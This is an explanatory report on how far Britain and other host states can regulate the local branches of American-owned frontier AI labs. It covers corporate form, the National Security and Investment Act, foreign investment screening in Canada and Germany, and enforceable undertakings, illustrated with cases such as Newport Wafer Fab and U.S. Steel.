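# What authority a host country has over the local branch of a foreign-owned frontier AI lab

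## What a local branch is and where a state's authority over it comes from

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of the best known are American or American-owned: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the Google unit that develops Gemini. All three have their top management in California and employ researchers in London. For these labs, Britain is the host country, where the local branch works, and the United States is the home country, where the parent company has its legal seat and management.

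A host government worried about dangerous models has good reason to look at such an office, because people who help design the models live in its territory and under its laws. However, much of what a safety regulator would want to inspect or stop is overseas. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Training and running it also require compute, the specialised hardware that fills large data centres. The host country may therefore have researchers who work on a model while the weights and compute are elsewhere.

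### Three powers, one of which stops at the border

Lawyers call a state's authority over people, property and events its jurisdiction, and they divide it into three powers. The power to legislate is the power to make rules. For example, Parliament could pass an act requiring AI labs to report dangerous test results. The power to adjudicate is the power of courts to hear cases, such as one against a lab that failed to report such a result. The power to enforce is the power to compel obedience, by sending officers into a building, freezing a bank account or putting someone in prison. A state often has the power to make rules for a foreign company but not the power to enforce them.

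A state can make rules for someone only if it has a recognised link to the person or the conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists the main links given in the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an American summary of the field. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

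Many lawyers treat effects as a separate ground for authority, because the conduct happens somewhere else. Suppose a lab trains a model in Texas and a criminal uses it to shut down a British hospital. Britain would have a claim based on effects even if the lab had never had an office there. But a service sold worldwide has effects almost everywhere, so dozens of states could make the same claim. Claims based on nationality overlap too, since the United States may regulate what an American company does in London, and Britain may forbid a British researcher to do something in California.

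The classic authority on the limits of a state's power abroad is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey had prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the steamer put in at Constantinople. The court let the prosecution stand and gave states wide freedom to extend their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to events abroad. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a treaty or some other rule allows it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey. Many lawyers have since rejected the court's broad view of how far a state's laws and courts can reach, and ask for a genuine link between the state and the conduct, but hardly anyone disputes the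 limit on enforcement.

British police cannot enter a data centre in Oregon, even if a British statute clearly covers what happens inside. But Britain can give a company an order about its conduct abroad and impose penalties in Britain if it refuses. A local branch's main legal value to its host is that it puts people and property where the host can act against them. The weight of such an order depends on how much the parent company stands to lose in the host country and whether the home government will help or obstruct.

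A host country has a legal claim over a data centre on its soil, but Richardson and colleagues point out that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. They collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and tried to identify the operator of each. American firms operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough, because investment stands in for computing capacity and more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. They are still high enough to matter to a government that equates local construction with local control, since an American operator in Britain has to take account of the US government as well as the British one.

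### Subsidiaries and unincorporated branches

In everyday speech, "branch" can mean either of two legal forms. A subsidiary is a separate company formed under the host country's law and owned by the parent. An unincorporated branch is a place of business in the host country that is legally part of the parent.

The difference comes from separate legal personality, the rule that a company is a legal person distinct from its owners. English law has held firmly to this rule since *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, had turned his business into a company and owned all but six of its 20,007 shares. When it failed, the House of Lords refused to make him pay its debts because they belonged to the company. Likewise, if a British regulator fines a multinational's London subsidiary, the subsidiary owes the money, not its parent. If a court orders the subsidiary to produce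 a document, the order binds only the subsidiary, and a parent in California can reply that the document belongs to the parent, a separate legal person that was never before the court.

An unincorporated branch is part of the parent company, not a separate legal person. A contract that the London office signs is the parent's contract, and an order against the office is an order against the whole company. A foreign company that opens an establishment in Britain must also register it with Companies House, the public registry, and name someone there who can accept legal papers. The host can therefore reach the parent more directly through a branch than through a subsidiary, but it has no local company with its own directors, accounts and assets for a court to take charge of. Parents often prefer subsidiaries because they contain liability.

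The choice of form also settles the branch's nationality. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911 that supplied electricity in Catalonia through subsidiaries. By the time of the dispute, according to Belgium, Belgians held most of its shares. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and its assets passed to a Spanish buyer. Belgium sued Spain for the Belgian shareholders' losses, and the court dismissed the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that any wrong had been done to the company, so only the company's own state could bring a claim, regardless of the shareholders' nationality. That state was Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office.

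An AI lab's London subsidiary is therefore British, even if an American parent owns every share. Britain can regulate it on grounds of both territory and nationality. The subsidiary's nationality does not extend to the parent, which remains American. But *Barcelona Traction* concerned which government may bring an international claim on a company's behalf, and governments remain free to write laws based on who controls a company instead of where it is registered. Investment treaties have also given many foreign shareholders claims of their own, which the Belgian investors in that case lacked.

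### The London offices in 2026

Google DeepMind is by far the largest of the three research operations in London, though its exact headcount is hard to find. The best recent indication comes from a labour dispute. In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them, and according to Fortune (2026) recognition would cover around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, which may not be everyone who works there. Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), if such talks fail, the unions can go to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British public body that can impose recognition on the employer. The dispute is not about AI safety, but it shows host-country law applying in full because the staff and their workplace are both in Britain,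 regardless of where the models are.

OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller and growing fast. In April 2026 OpenAI had around 200 people in London, working in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, and had taken an office for 544, due to open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Few of the London staff were researchers. *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026) put the number at 30 in February. But their work is close to the core of the business. According to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*, OpenAI said that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier model research, and its chief research officer credited them with a role in GPT-5.2 and the coding tool Codex.

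Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London that same April, 60 of them AI researchers, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reports that the company's regional head described the 60 as safety researchers, which would make the London office unusually interesting to a safety regulator. The new premises hold 800 people, about four times the staff at the time (Constantin, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, 2026). The British government has welcomed this growth and, according to Shehadi's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, regularly talks to American companies about helping them expand.

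Besides London, Anthropic had offices in Dublin and Zurich by November 2025 and was about to add Paris and Munich, according to Anthropic (2025). Dublin, Paris and Munich are in the European Union, while Zurich is under Swiss law and London is under British law. One lab can therefore face three separate legal systems, and it can move a research team between them without moving any servers.

OpenAI's computing capacity in Britain has not grown along with its staff there. The company put its main British data centre project on hold in the same month that it announced its permanent London office. Shehadi attributes the pause to uncertainty over copyright law and high energy costs.

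### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind's history shows how widely practical control of a company can diverge from legal ownership, and how little the law responds when the two converge again. The company began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million. DeepMind sold partly to gain access to Google's compute. British politicians paid the sale almost no attention; the AI Now Institute, an American research group, found no formal government statement on it and only one mention of DeepMind in that year's parliamentary record, in a House of Lords debate on research funding. In 2018 the British investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the deal and whether it could still be undone.

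For years after buying DeepMind, Google left it largely to itself. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis continued to run it from London, and it stayed a distinct entity within Google until 2023, when Google combined it with Google Brain, its own AI lab in California. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the merger to staff as a way to speed up progress. Hassabis led the combined unit, so for a while an executive in London ran much of an American company's AI work. ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg column, compares the DeepMind of those years to a "semi-autonomous republic within the multinational". But the column says this autonomy depended on Google, which had paid for the right to run DeepMind as it pleased and could use that right whenever it chose.

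On 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to him. The post covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis gave up daily management to become chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, with an advisory role and an office in London. Kavukcuoglu and the head of an important coding project had already moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Oversight of Gemini had also been passing to Kavukcuoglu for some time, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO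 role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the announcement as formalizing that shift.

Within weeks, Google was also planning to transfer a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs department, whose work includes lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff worried the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. Meanwhile, Google's commitment to London as a workplace, if anything, grew. It had just finished a large new building at King's Cross, and in November Alessi's *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* (2026) announced a plan to buy the neighbouring 6 Pancras Square as well.

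Until August, the head of Google DeepMind lived in London, where a minister could call him in and a court could summon him. His successor in daily control lives in California, so the British government can no longer compel the person running the lab to appear and can only ask.

The reshuffle of August 2026 moved executives around inside Google's parent group, Alphabet, but changed very little in law. The British company involved is DeepMind Technologies Limited, and its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows that it had only ever loosely matched the working organisation. Its entire share capital is one share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, owned by a British holding company whose ultimate parent is Alphabet. The company had two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan; neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu was on the board. The directors wrote that the 2023 merger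 with Google Brain, which reshaped Google's AI research, "had no impact on the operations of the company". Nothing in the August 2026 announcement transferred the share, moved the registered office or made the company less British, so Britain could lawfully demand everything of it on 6 August that it could on 4 August.

The same accounts show what Britain would find if it tried to seize the company. DeepMind Technologies sold £1,325 million worth of research to other Alphabet companies in 2024. Its tangible assets came to £176,000, all furniture and fittings, and the computer equipment on its books had depreciated to nothing. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in the year, an average of about 840 kilowatts, while a large AI training site draws hundreds of megawatts. Two thirds of its £687 million in total assets was money owed by other Alphabet companies. Another £212 million was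 tax due back to it, the only large asset a British authority could take without anyone's cooperation. Other Alphabet companies employed the researchers and charged it about £1 billion for staff and related costs. The unions addressed their 2026 letter to Google UK, and a safety regulator would have to take similar care over which company to address.

### The example branch

Real labs differ in these details and rarely publish them, so the example branch here is a simple hypothetical one, a London subsidiary with 300 research staff. It is larger than OpenAI's or Anthropic's London research team was in early 2026, and much smaller than Google DeepMind's. Its parent is American, and the model weights and compute are in the United States. The subsidiary employs its own staff, unlike DeepMind Technologies.

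| Element | Where it is | Which state can physically reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 researchers living in and around London | UK; the US only if they travel there |
| Premises | A leased office in London | UK |
| Local company | On the register at Companies House, with a British bank account | UK, including its directors if they live there |
| Local data | Laptops, notebooks, personnel files, messages saved on office machines | UK |
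| Code | Main store on American servers; partial working copies on London machines | US for the main store, UK for the copies |
| Weights | On American servers; London staff use them over a remote connection | US |
| Compute | Data centres in the United States | US |
| Senior decisions | Executives and board in California | US; the UK only while one of them is visiting |

A researcher in London can work on a model that stays in the United States. In the example, the researcher types a command, a machine in the United States carries it out, and text or a graph comes back to the screen. Officers who raided the office might find the graph, but they would not find the model. The parent could also shut off every London account within minutes, and no British officer could switch them on again.

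Suppose Britain ordered the branch to stop work on a dangerous training run. The order would be valid because it concerned the conduct of a British company in Britain, and a court could enforce it against all 300 researchers. But the run would continue if colleagues in California took over the work. An order to explain the run would be more effective while the researchers remained in London, because they know what they built, what the tests showed and who decided to continue.

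The table would change if the parent also served British customers from a data centre in Britain. A copy of the weights would then be in the country, and officers with a warrant could reach the machines that held it, though they might not be able to get usable weights out of encrypted hardware without the operator's help.

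## Investment screening: when a government can review a foreign owner

Britain's widest power over who may own a company in the country comes from the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since 4 January 2022. It allows a minister to review a change of ownership or control, which the Act calls a trigger event, and to impose conditions on the deal, block it or undo it on national security grounds. The minister cannot intervene under the Act without a trigger event, and an AI lab can train a dangerous model without one occurring.

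### How a review works

A trigger event takes place when someone gains control of an organisation or an asset. A buyer gains control of a company when its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50% or reaches 75%. It also gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution, or any interest or right that gives it material influence over the company's policy. An investor with 15% of the shares and a seat on the board might have material influence. The buyer's nationality makes no difference, so one British company buying another can cause a trigger event.

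The target company may also be foreign, as long as it carries on activities in the United Kingdom or supplies goods or services to people there. If an overseas fund bought 30% of the example branch's American parent, and the parent sold its model to British customers, Britain could review a deal that two foreign parties had signed in California.

Buyers must notify the government and wait for approval before they acquire shares or votes, at the levels above, in companies that do certain kinds of work in 17 sensitive areas of the economy. If they complete the purchase without approval, it is void. Buyers of assets, or of material influence alone, don't have to notify the government, but many do so voluntarily because the minister could otherwise intervene later.

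AI is one of the 17 areas listed in the regulations *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), which count only activity in the United Kingdom. *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. A chatbot's underlying model fits that definition well enough. But to fall within the AI area, the company must also research or develop AI for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

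General research on a language model does not obviously have any of those purposes. A London team that trained a model to find and repair software flaws would be doing cyber security, which the schedule defines as the protection of systems and their users. A team measuring how well the same model could break into a network might argue that its work falls outside the definition. It is odd that a buyer's duty to notify the government of a frontier lab's sale depends on this distinction.

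The government is rewriting the schedule. The UK government's July 2025 consultation paper, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025), proposed to drop companies that merely use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes and to add companies whose development work creates or improves the capabilities of AI. The added category describes a frontier lab much better than the three purposes do. The expected effect was only one to ten fewer notifications a year. After complaints that the draft was still too broad, the government's March 2026 response, under the same title, promised to exclude users of licensed third-party systems and to concentrate on companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. It also promised to reconsider which kinds of model testing have a real connection to national security. The new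 rules still needed secondary legislation at the end of September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

Once the government has accepted a notification, the minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. To call it in, the minister must reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened or is on the way and that it may create a risk to national security. The minister can also call in a deal that nobody notified, but must do so within six months of learning of it and within five years of the deal happening. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer broke the duty to notify.

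A full assessment takes up to 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45 and then, with the buyer's agreement, for longer. Time spent answering formal demands for information doesn't count toward these limits. During the assessment, an interim order can forbid steps that would undermine the outcome, such as merging the two companies' computer systems.

At the end of the review, the minister either clears the deal or makes a final order. To make an order, the minister must find it more likely than not that the trigger event has created, or would create, a risk to national security. The terms must be necessary and proportionate to that risk, but the Act otherwise leaves them open. An order can require people to do or stop doing particular things, and can appoint someone to supervise. It can cover conduct abroad by British nationals, residents and companies, and by anyone who carries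 on business in the United Kingdom. An American parent that sells directly to British customers probably meets that last description, though one that only owns a British subsidiary could dispute it.

The minister may call in each trigger event only once. If the government clears the purchase of an AI lab without conditions, it cannot return to the deal three years later, even if the lab's models have become more dangerous, unless someone gave it false or misleading information. But the minister must keep a final order under review and can vary it.

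Disobeying an order, or completing a notifiable purchase without approval, is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The minister can instead fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For disobedience, the minister can add a daily fine of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Turnover includes the businesses that the offender owns or controls, but not the ones that own the offender. A 5% fine would be about £66 million for DeepMind Technologies, which had sales of £1,325 million in 2024, and about $20 billion for Alphabet, which took in roughly $400 billion in 2025. Under the Act, if a company commits an offence with a director's consent or through a director's neglect, the director is also guilty, and "director" includes anyone whose stake gives them material influence over the company's policy. A parent that told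 its London subsidiary to ignore an order could therefore face its own penalty, based on its own larger turnover, even though the two are separate legal persons.

A company that objects to an order can ask for judicial review, in which a court considers whether the minister acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. It has 28 days to file the claim, except in exceptional circumstances. It can appeal separately against a fine, which the court can reduce. In November 2024 the High Court rejected the first full challenge to a final order. The government had ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian shareholders under British sanctions, to sell Upp, a small broadband provider in eastern England. The court gave ministers wide latitude in judging national security, and an AI lab challenging an order would face the same deference.

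### How often the government intervenes

The figures for April 2025 to March 2026 appear in three law firms' summaries of the government's annual report: Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026*.

| Stage | Number, 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| of which compulsory | 1,135 |
| of which voluntary | 147 |
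| of which seeking approval after completion | 42 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,220 |
| Notified deals called in | 54 (4.4% of those reviewed) |
| Deals called in that nobody had notified | 6 |
| Called-in deals cleared without conditions | 44 |
| Final orders | 9 |

Notifications rose 15% from the previous year and final orders fell from 17 to nine, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Eight of the nine orders allowed the deal with conditions. The ninth prohibited a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a British graphene company. RUSI counts one prohibition in the year before, none in 2023–24 and five in 2022–23.

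Acquirers linked to Britain were involved in 52% of the call-ins, Chinese acquirers in 30% and American ones in 23%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one deal can involve several buyers or nationalities. American ownership evidently does not exempt a deal from review, although these figures do not adjust for how many deals each country's investors make. Defence accounted for 58% of notifications. Britain uses the Act a few times a year, mostly for military and industrial technology, and nothing in the yearly totals suggests that it has become a way to supervise AI labs.

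### Newport Wafer Fab

The best-known reversal of a completed deal involved Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, then the largest semiconductor factory in Britain. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, raised its stake in the factory's parent company from 14% to 100%. Ministers did not stop the purchase at the time.

The Act was not yet in force when Nexperia increased its stake in the Newport company in July 2021, but it covers trigger events from 12 November 2020 onwards. Ministers had six months from January 2022 to call in older deals they already knew about. The business secretary called in the Newport deal on 25 May 2022, and on 16 November 2022 a later business secretary ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company. Nexperia had owned 14% before the deal, so the order reversed only the increase.

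The government gave two main reasons, neither of which depended on any wrongdoing by Nexperia. First, Nexperia might bring work on compound semiconductors, an advanced class of chip, back to the site and undermine Britain's own capabilities. Second, the factory was close to a cluster of Welsh companies in the same field. Nexperia might obtain their expertise, and their links to the site might exclude them from future national security projects.

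Nexperia challenged the order in court while also looking for a buyer. In November 2023 it agreed to sell the factory to Vishay, an American chipmaker, for $177 million, and the sale closed in March 2024 after the British government approved it. The factory remained foreign-owned, but its owner was now American rather than Chinese. Nexperia's later dispute with the Dutch government arose under a different kind of law, an emergency statute.

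A forced sale suited the Newport factory because its value was in its clean rooms and machines, which stayed in place when the owner changed. If Britain ordered the parent of the example branch to sell it, the buyer would get a lease, some laptops, partial copies of the code and 300 employment contracts that the researchers could end by resigning. The old owner would still have the weights and compute in America, and could offer the best researchers jobs there.

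### What could count as a trigger event at an AI lab

The Act does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, which took place almost seven years before the earliest deals ministers can review under it. In *A Lost Decade*, Davies quotes Ian Hogarth's suggestion that Britain "buy DeepMind out of Google", but ministers cannot use the Act to order that sale. It would require Google's agreement or a new law.

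Nothing Google has done since looks like a promising substitute. It already owned both labs that it merged in 2023, and no shares or votes changed hands when Google DeepMind got a new chief in August 2026. The Act is concerned with people who gain control for themselves, and a manager exercises control on the owner's behalf, though a determined lawyer might still argue that the new chief had acquired a right to influence DeepMind's policy. The same reasoning applies when any parent moves its senior managers out of the host country, even if the local branch loses all its independence as a result.

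Transferring shares within a corporate group would have more legal effect than relocating the chief executive. If Alphabet moved DeepMind Technologies' single share from one of its holding companies to another, the new holding company would gain control of DeepMind. The law firm Bird & Bird (2022) notes that trigger events include dealings within a group. The transfer would need advance approval if DeepMind's British research fell within the AI schedule. The government could ask searching questions, but it would struggle to justify a final order, because Alphabet would own the company before and after. Transfers like this may later be exempt. Mills & Reeve describe government plans to relax the notification rules for some internal reorganisations.

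The minister has even weaker grounds to intervene when a lab opens a branch from scratch, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in London by taking offices and hiring people. On a literal reading, the founder of a new subsidiary does go from owning none of its shares to owning all of them. But the company has no staff or technology at that point, and the minister would have to show that acquiring it created a risk to national security. Hiring more researchers later is not an acquisition. A lease can be one, since land is an asset under the Act, but the risk would have to come from the use of that particular building.

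Of these cases, a transfer of code and patents is the one a host government is most likely to be able to review. The Act covers ideas, information and techniques with economic value, including source code, algorithms, software and trade secrets. Someone gains control of such an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct its use, more than before. So if the London subsidiary owned a new training method and assigned it to the American parent, the assignment could be a trigger event.

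British governments have used this power on deals that involved only technology. Their first prohibition, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026), published in August, is a decision on a Norwegian company's purchase of patent applications and know-how for advanced chipmaking from the University of Birmingham.

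Inside a corporate group, however, the parent may have nothing left to acquire. A group can write its internal research contracts, such as those between DeepMind Technologies and other Alphabet companies, so that the parent owns the results from the start. If the parent already has full use of the code, a later assignment of legal title may change nothing that the Act covers. Buyers of assets also have no duty to notify the government, and a researcher can copy code to California in seconds. The government would usually learn of the transfer afterwards, and even if it ordered the code returned, the people who had seen it would still know it. Export controls deal more directly with technology leaving a country, and China turned to its own when it reviewed Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

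The definition of an asset includes information held abroad if someone uses it in connection with activities in the United Kingdom. The weights of the example branch's model are on American servers, but researchers in London use them every day, so the weights probably qualify. If the parent sold them to another company, or granted it an exclusive licence, the British government could in principle call in the deal for review. It could also demand information from a buyer with no staff or property in Britain, though such a buyer might not comply.

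The British government has a more practical opportunity when the parent's ownership changes. Frontier labs need a lot of capital, and a big enough investor in one of them could pass 25% or gain material influence with less. The government could then call in the investment and negotiate with both sides while they wanted its approval. There are precedents for quite intrusive conditions. RUSI cites a 2025 order that required the buyer of Oxford NanoScience to keep manufacturing in, and supplying from, the United Kingdom. Katten, a law firm, says the remedies buyers should expect include information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data. At an AI lab, similar terms might keep a security team in London or restrict who could copy the weights.

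### How Canada and Germany differ

Under the Investment Canada Act, the Canadian government can review a foreigner's establishment of a new business in Canada, as well as the purchase of an existing one or a minority stake in it. A foreign lab that opened an office in Toronto would have to notify the government no later than 30 days after starting, and the government would then normally have 45 days to begin a national security review. After a review, the federal cabinet can take any measures it considers advisable to protect national security, including closing the business.

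Canada has ordered several foreign-owned technology businesses to close. The Government of Canada's *National security decisions* lists orders to dissolve two technology companies, Bluvec and Pegauni, in May 2024 and to wind up the Canadian business of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, in June 2025. The government also ordered TikTok's Canadian company to wind up in November 2024, but in March 2026 it allowed the company to stay in exchange for binding promises.

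For the example branch, the biggest difference between British and Canadian law is that Canada could have reviewed the branch when it opened and set conditions, whereas Britain must wait for a deal that may never happen. But a lab might open in Canada with ten people and an unremarkable model, pass the review easily, and then grow into something much more worrying without making another investment covered by Canadian law.

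In the European Union, each member state makes its own screening decisions. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and governments agreed on a new regulation to replace the 2019 screening regulation. It requires every member state to have a screening system that covers at least a common set of sensitive sectors, including AI. The requirement does not extend to businesses that a foreign investor builds from scratch, though member states may choose to cover them.

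Germany's rules, as amended in 2021, focus on acquisitions. A buyer from outside the EU and its close trading partners must notify the economics ministry before taking 20% or more of the votes in a German company that develops certain kinds of AI. The definition is based on what the product could do, and covers self-improving AI goods that someone could use to carry out cyberattacks automatically, impersonate people to spread disinformation, or monitor people by analysing their speech, biometric features or movements. A frontier model could plausibly do several of these whatever its makers intended, so the German test seems to fit such models better than Britain's three purposes. Germany would still have no acquisition to review if an American lab opened a Munich office and hired its own staff.

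### Whether AI safety counts as national security

If a trigger event occurs in Britain, it is unclear whether the minister could use a final order to make a lab safer. The Act does not define national security, and this omission can reasonably be read in two ways.

On the broad reading, the most dangerous AI risks are already national security risks. A model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or shuts down a power grid, threatens the country much as a hostile state would. In the foreword to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025), its annual report for 2024–25, a minister warned that technologies like AI could reshape "everything from the future of work to our national security". In the same year the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. RUSI finds that concerns in actual cases go "far beyond traditional 'national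 security'" and include assured British access to important capabilities. After the LetterOne judgment, a court is unlikely to rule that a model capable of such attacks has nothing to do with security.

The narrow reading relies on a different part of the Act, which requires a final order to address a risk that arises from the trigger event. Official policy is therefore to assess the buyer as well as the target. Stevens & Bolton's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a law firm's guide, describes two of the tests: acquirer risk, which is whether something about the buyer makes its control dangerous, and control risk, which is whether the amount of control does. If a lab's model would be equally dangerous under its old owner, the sale has not created the danger. On this reading, an order to test every new model for dangerous capabilities would be general safety regulation, which is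 not what Parliament passed the Act for.

The narrow reading is more convincing about cause, even if the broad one is right about what national security includes. A British lab might have a model that could help someone make a pathogen. If the buyer plans to publish the weights, dismiss the team that tests for such dangers or move the model to poorly protected servers, the risk comes from the takeover, and an order against those plans should survive in court. If the buyer plans to run the lab exactly as before, a minister would have trouble justifying the same order. Harms such as bad medical advice or biased hiring tools would probably fall outside the Act on either reading.

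British ministers have also sought powers that do not depend on a takeover. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

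## Binding promises made by foreign owners

Until Parliament passes powers of that kind, British ministers depend largely on what foreign labs agree to do. Such an agreement can be made binding through an undertaking, which is a promise by an investor to a government or regulator that a court can enforce. Investors usually give undertakings in return for something, most often approval to buy a company. A government's bargaining position is therefore strongest just before it grants the approval, because afterwards it has little left to offer.

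Foreign owners' promises take four legal forms, though companies tend to call all of them "commitments".

| Form | When the government can get it | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise under takeover rules | During a bid for a public company | The Takeover Panel, through the High Court | A period that the bidder states |
| Condition in a screening order | When a minister reviews a deal | The minister, with fines, court orders or prosecution | Until the minister changes or revokes it |
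| Undertaking under investment law | During a review of a foreign investment, as in Canada | The industry minister, through a court | A stated term, or indefinitely |
| Memorandum of understanding | At any time | Nobody | As long as both sides wish |

A screening condition is strictly an order, since the minister can impose it without the owner's consent, but its terms often resemble a negotiated promise. When a Singaporean company, Intelligent Safety Electronics, took full ownership of FireAngel, a British maker of smoke alarms, the UK Government let the deal stand but required security vetting for some directors and executives. FireAngel also had to control visits to its sites, keep sending product samples to an accredited tester, and appoint a vetted security officer to oversee data handling and software updates. The UK Government's *Acquisition of FireAngel Safety Technology Group Plc*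 (2026), a notice of changes to the order, lists the Singaporean buyer, the Chinese company behind it, and FireAngel as parties. An order about an AI lab could bind both parent and subsidiary in the same way.

In a deal involving the aerospace company Ligeance, British ministers put a government observer on the board of the subsidiary that did the sensitive work, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). They also impose conditions on American owners. Oxford Nanoscience, which had to keep its production in Britain, had a US-owned buyer, according to CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies*. But ministers could set these terms only because each case involved an acquisition.

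### How Canada negotiates and polices an undertaking

Canada has the most fully developed system for taking promises from foreign investors on national security grounds. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Administrative Note on National Security Undertakings* describes the process. When the industry minister orders a full review, the investor receives a summary of the government's concerns and can reply with written undertakings that address each one. The Canadian business and the seller may also offer undertakings. Officials suggest changes, normally within five business days, and the investor has the same time to respond. The review ends if the industry minister is satisfied that the undertakings remove the danger to national security and the public safety minister agrees. Otherwise the case goes to the cabinet, which can block the investment, allow it with conditions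 or force a sale under the Government of Canada's *Investment Canada Act* (2024).

Officials want promises they can check, so they generally refuse wording such as "intends to" or "plans to". They suggest terms such as independent or Canadian directors, separate communications systems for the local business, limits on what that business may share with its owner, and security-cleared staff in particular jobs. To monitor compliance, they can ask for regular reports, a right to enter premises and inspect systems, and an outside monitor paid by the investor. Several of these terms would suit an AI lab with little redrafting.

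An undertaking should last as long as officials expect the security concern to last. It can also run indefinitely. The company may then ask the minister to amend or end it, normally no more than once a year unless circumstances change materially.

If a company breaks its promise, the minister first demands that it stop the breach, put it right or show that there was none. If the company does not comply, the minister can ask a court to order performance. Under the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Investment Canada Act* (2024), the court can add a penalty of up to C$25,000 for each day of the breach, or more if regulations set a higher figure. At C$25,000 a day, a year-long breach would cost about C$9 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford. The court can also order the investor to sell the business, and that threat should matter more to most owners.

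### U.S. Steel and Stelco

Canada tested an earlier version of this system in court after U.S. Steel bought Stelco, a steelmaker in Hamilton, Ontario. The purchase needed approval in 2007 under a separate economic test, which required a likely "net benefit" to Canada. U.S. Steel gave 31 undertakings to win approval, including one on employment and one on production. It then cut jobs and production as demand for steel collapsed in the financial crisis.

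The minister sent a demand in May 2009, rejected the company's explanation, and in July had the attorney general ask the court for an order to comply and a penalty of C$10,000 a day for each of the two breaches, counted from 1 November 2008. The government sued the American parent as well as the Canadian subsidiary. The Federal Court (2010) noted that neither side disputed that the undertakings were binding. U.S. Steel challenged the penalty, arguing that daily fines without a limit amounted to criminal punishment and that the company should therefore have the constitutional protections of a criminal defendant.

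The Canadian courts rejected that argument, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal on 24 November 2011, according to Mondaq. By then the case had lasted more than two years. The employment and production undertakings at its centre had expired in October 2010, after three years, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. If the court had counted both breaches every day until they expired, the penalty would have been less than C$15 million. U.S. Steel had separately promised to invest C$200 million in the business.

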